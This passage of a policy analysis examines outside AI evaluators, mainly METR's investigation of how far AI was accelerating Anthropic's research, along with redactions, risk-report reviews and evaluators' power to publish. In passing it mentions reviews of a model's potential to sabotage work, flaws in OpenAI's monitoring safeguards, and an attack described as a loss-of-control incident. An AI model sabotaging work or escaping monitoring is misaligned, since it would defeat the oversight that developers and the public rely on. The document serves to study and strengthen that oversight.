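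Nobody outside the dispute has enough evidence to settle it. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and people who have just lost their jobs may not know or accept the real reason. But the effect on evaluators doesn't depend entirely on who is right. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't judge how much is safe to tell METR, and the easiest response is to say less. Even if the dismissals were fully justified, OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing rules on what staff may discuss with evaluators.

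The evaluators might not notice when an engineer is being cautious, because the interview can look much like one with an engineer who has nothing to report.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best test so far of what deep access can achieve began a month before the pledges. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly accelerates the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared safeguards. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the investigation was separate from the embedded programme (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

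METR published its results on 5 November. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their previous rate on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

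The estimate depended on inside information. Anthropic had trained several models that it had not released, and Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that the acceleration becomes clear only when these are included. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. An evaluator who tested only public models could reasonably have argued that the trend had not changed.

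*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR also had doubts and that its team disagreed about some of the results. The acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. Employees who used the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and it is too far above 1.9 to be a good guide to the speed of the whole company.

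Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). After METR published its report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

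She may be right, but the figures aren't enough to tell. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below a doubling, and the interval extends well to either side of 2. The comparison also starts from the rate before October 2025, when AI was probably already helping. If AI had raised that earlier rate by 10%, progress would now be about 2.1 times the rate without AI (1.9 × 1.1). But if AI caused 60% of the acceleration, and only that part counts, the figure falls to about 1.5. Anyone using the threshold as a warning has to choose the baseline and decide which part of the acceleration counts before the measurements arrive.

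### What the redactions concealed

Under the terms of this investigation, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

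This matters more because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine them. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation of why people discount advice also applies, because readers can see METR's opinion but not most of its reasons.

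McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, since developers could use a description of what speeds up AI research to speed up their own. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the redactions protect its lead over competitors.

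Evidence can be checked without being published. A second evaluator, or one of the government testing institutes, could examine the redacted material in confidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. Readers would then have two judgements to rely on, and rivals would get no more information.

### What Anthropic changed

The clearest effect of METR's reviews has been on Anthropic's documents. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR had reviewed a version dated 11 February, received a revised one on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match.

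METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's general risk report of February. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey's sample size and question framing, and said the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relies substantially on evidence that is not public, including the survey. In November, METR reported an acceleration of the kind it had said Anthropic overlooked.

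These reviews are encouraging for the fourth premise, that an adviser keeps giving unwelcome warnings. METR criticised Anthropic publicly in May and still received deeper access that autumn. It does not always find against the company. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) that METR, in its October review of another part of the August risk report, questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. However, METR's embedded team has been at work only since October, too short a time to see whether familiarity softens its judgement.

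A company can improve the reasoning in a risk report and still train the same model on the same schedule. In his November statement, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, an account of where it stood against its safety policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. The statement did not specify those steps or mention delaying a release or slowing any training.

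METR's influence on those steps would be hard to measure in any case. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so Anthropic might have taken the same steps without the investigation. Anthropic also had other reasons to act, since by then it had promised to embed evaluators, signed the White House accord and prepared to sell shares to the public.

The timing of the training runs suggests that AI development may have a lot of inertia. One of the unreleased models finished training in August or September and another in September or October, around the time that Amodei called for slower progress. He was asking the industry to slow down together, so this does not show that he was insincere, but it does mean that Anthropic probably finished training two more models while METR was still investigating. A warning that arrives only in a final report may be too late for the models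 that prompted it, whereas an evaluator working inside the company can raise the problem the same week.

There is some evidence that OpenAI changed its safeguards. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, after a short earlier placement, OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the faults affecting the safeguards it was using, although they had not verified this.

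### The power to publish

No embedded evaluator can stop a training run or delay a release. At Anthropic, that power belongs to senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), reads the policy as giving all of them a say over major advances in capability, but the company can change the policy whenever it likes. The trust may also request an outside review of a risk report, though he notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) that it had not done so for the August report.

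METR's position at Anthropic therefore differs from that of any adviser at NASA. METR can make its objections public, but nobody at Anthropic is required to respond to them. Scolese and O'Connor could take their objection to the NASA administrator, who had to hear it before overruling them, but they had no assurance that the public would hear it.

Evaluators' right to publish can lead a developer to fix a problem to avoid press coverage of it. This is most likely when the fault is easy to demonstrate and easy to fix, as with the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. It is less likely with a warning about acceleration. Anthropic already knew that AI was speeding up its research and had said so in August, so METR had little disbelief to overcome. But the warning calls for slower development, which would badly hurt a company's competitive position if its rivals did not slow down too.

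Publishing a warning like that has to work mainly by informing people who can pressure the developer or bind all developers at once. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified in writing to the US Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Boise State Public Radio reports that the study of Anthropic added to concern about AI that builds more powerful AI, and that some people in the field are calling for regulation. In November, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Outside scrutiny is clearly growing, but the attack was public before METR reported on it, and it would be a mistake to credit the evaluators with the lawsuit.

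Redactions in METR's published reports do the most harm when the decision-maker is a legislator. Anthropic's managers can read the full evidence whatever METR publishes, but a senator who wants to restrict AI development has to defend the proposal in a hearing, where a company's lobbyist can point out that most of the evidence is missing.

Outside pressure may also work against caution. Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share offering in history when METR announced that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Some investors may have seen this as a danger, but others will have seen a company pulling ahead of its competitors.

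Requiring developers to respond to evaluators' findings would strengthen the evaluators' position without giving them a veto. As a small precedent, in October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, an openly available model, together with OpenAI's follow-up. If developers' responses to every serious finding were published this way, and recorded whether the developer had changed a document, a safeguard, a training run or a release date, outsiders could see how often a warning led to more than a revised report. The record should also include what the developer had planned before it heard the warning, so that outsiders can judge whether the warning changed those plans.
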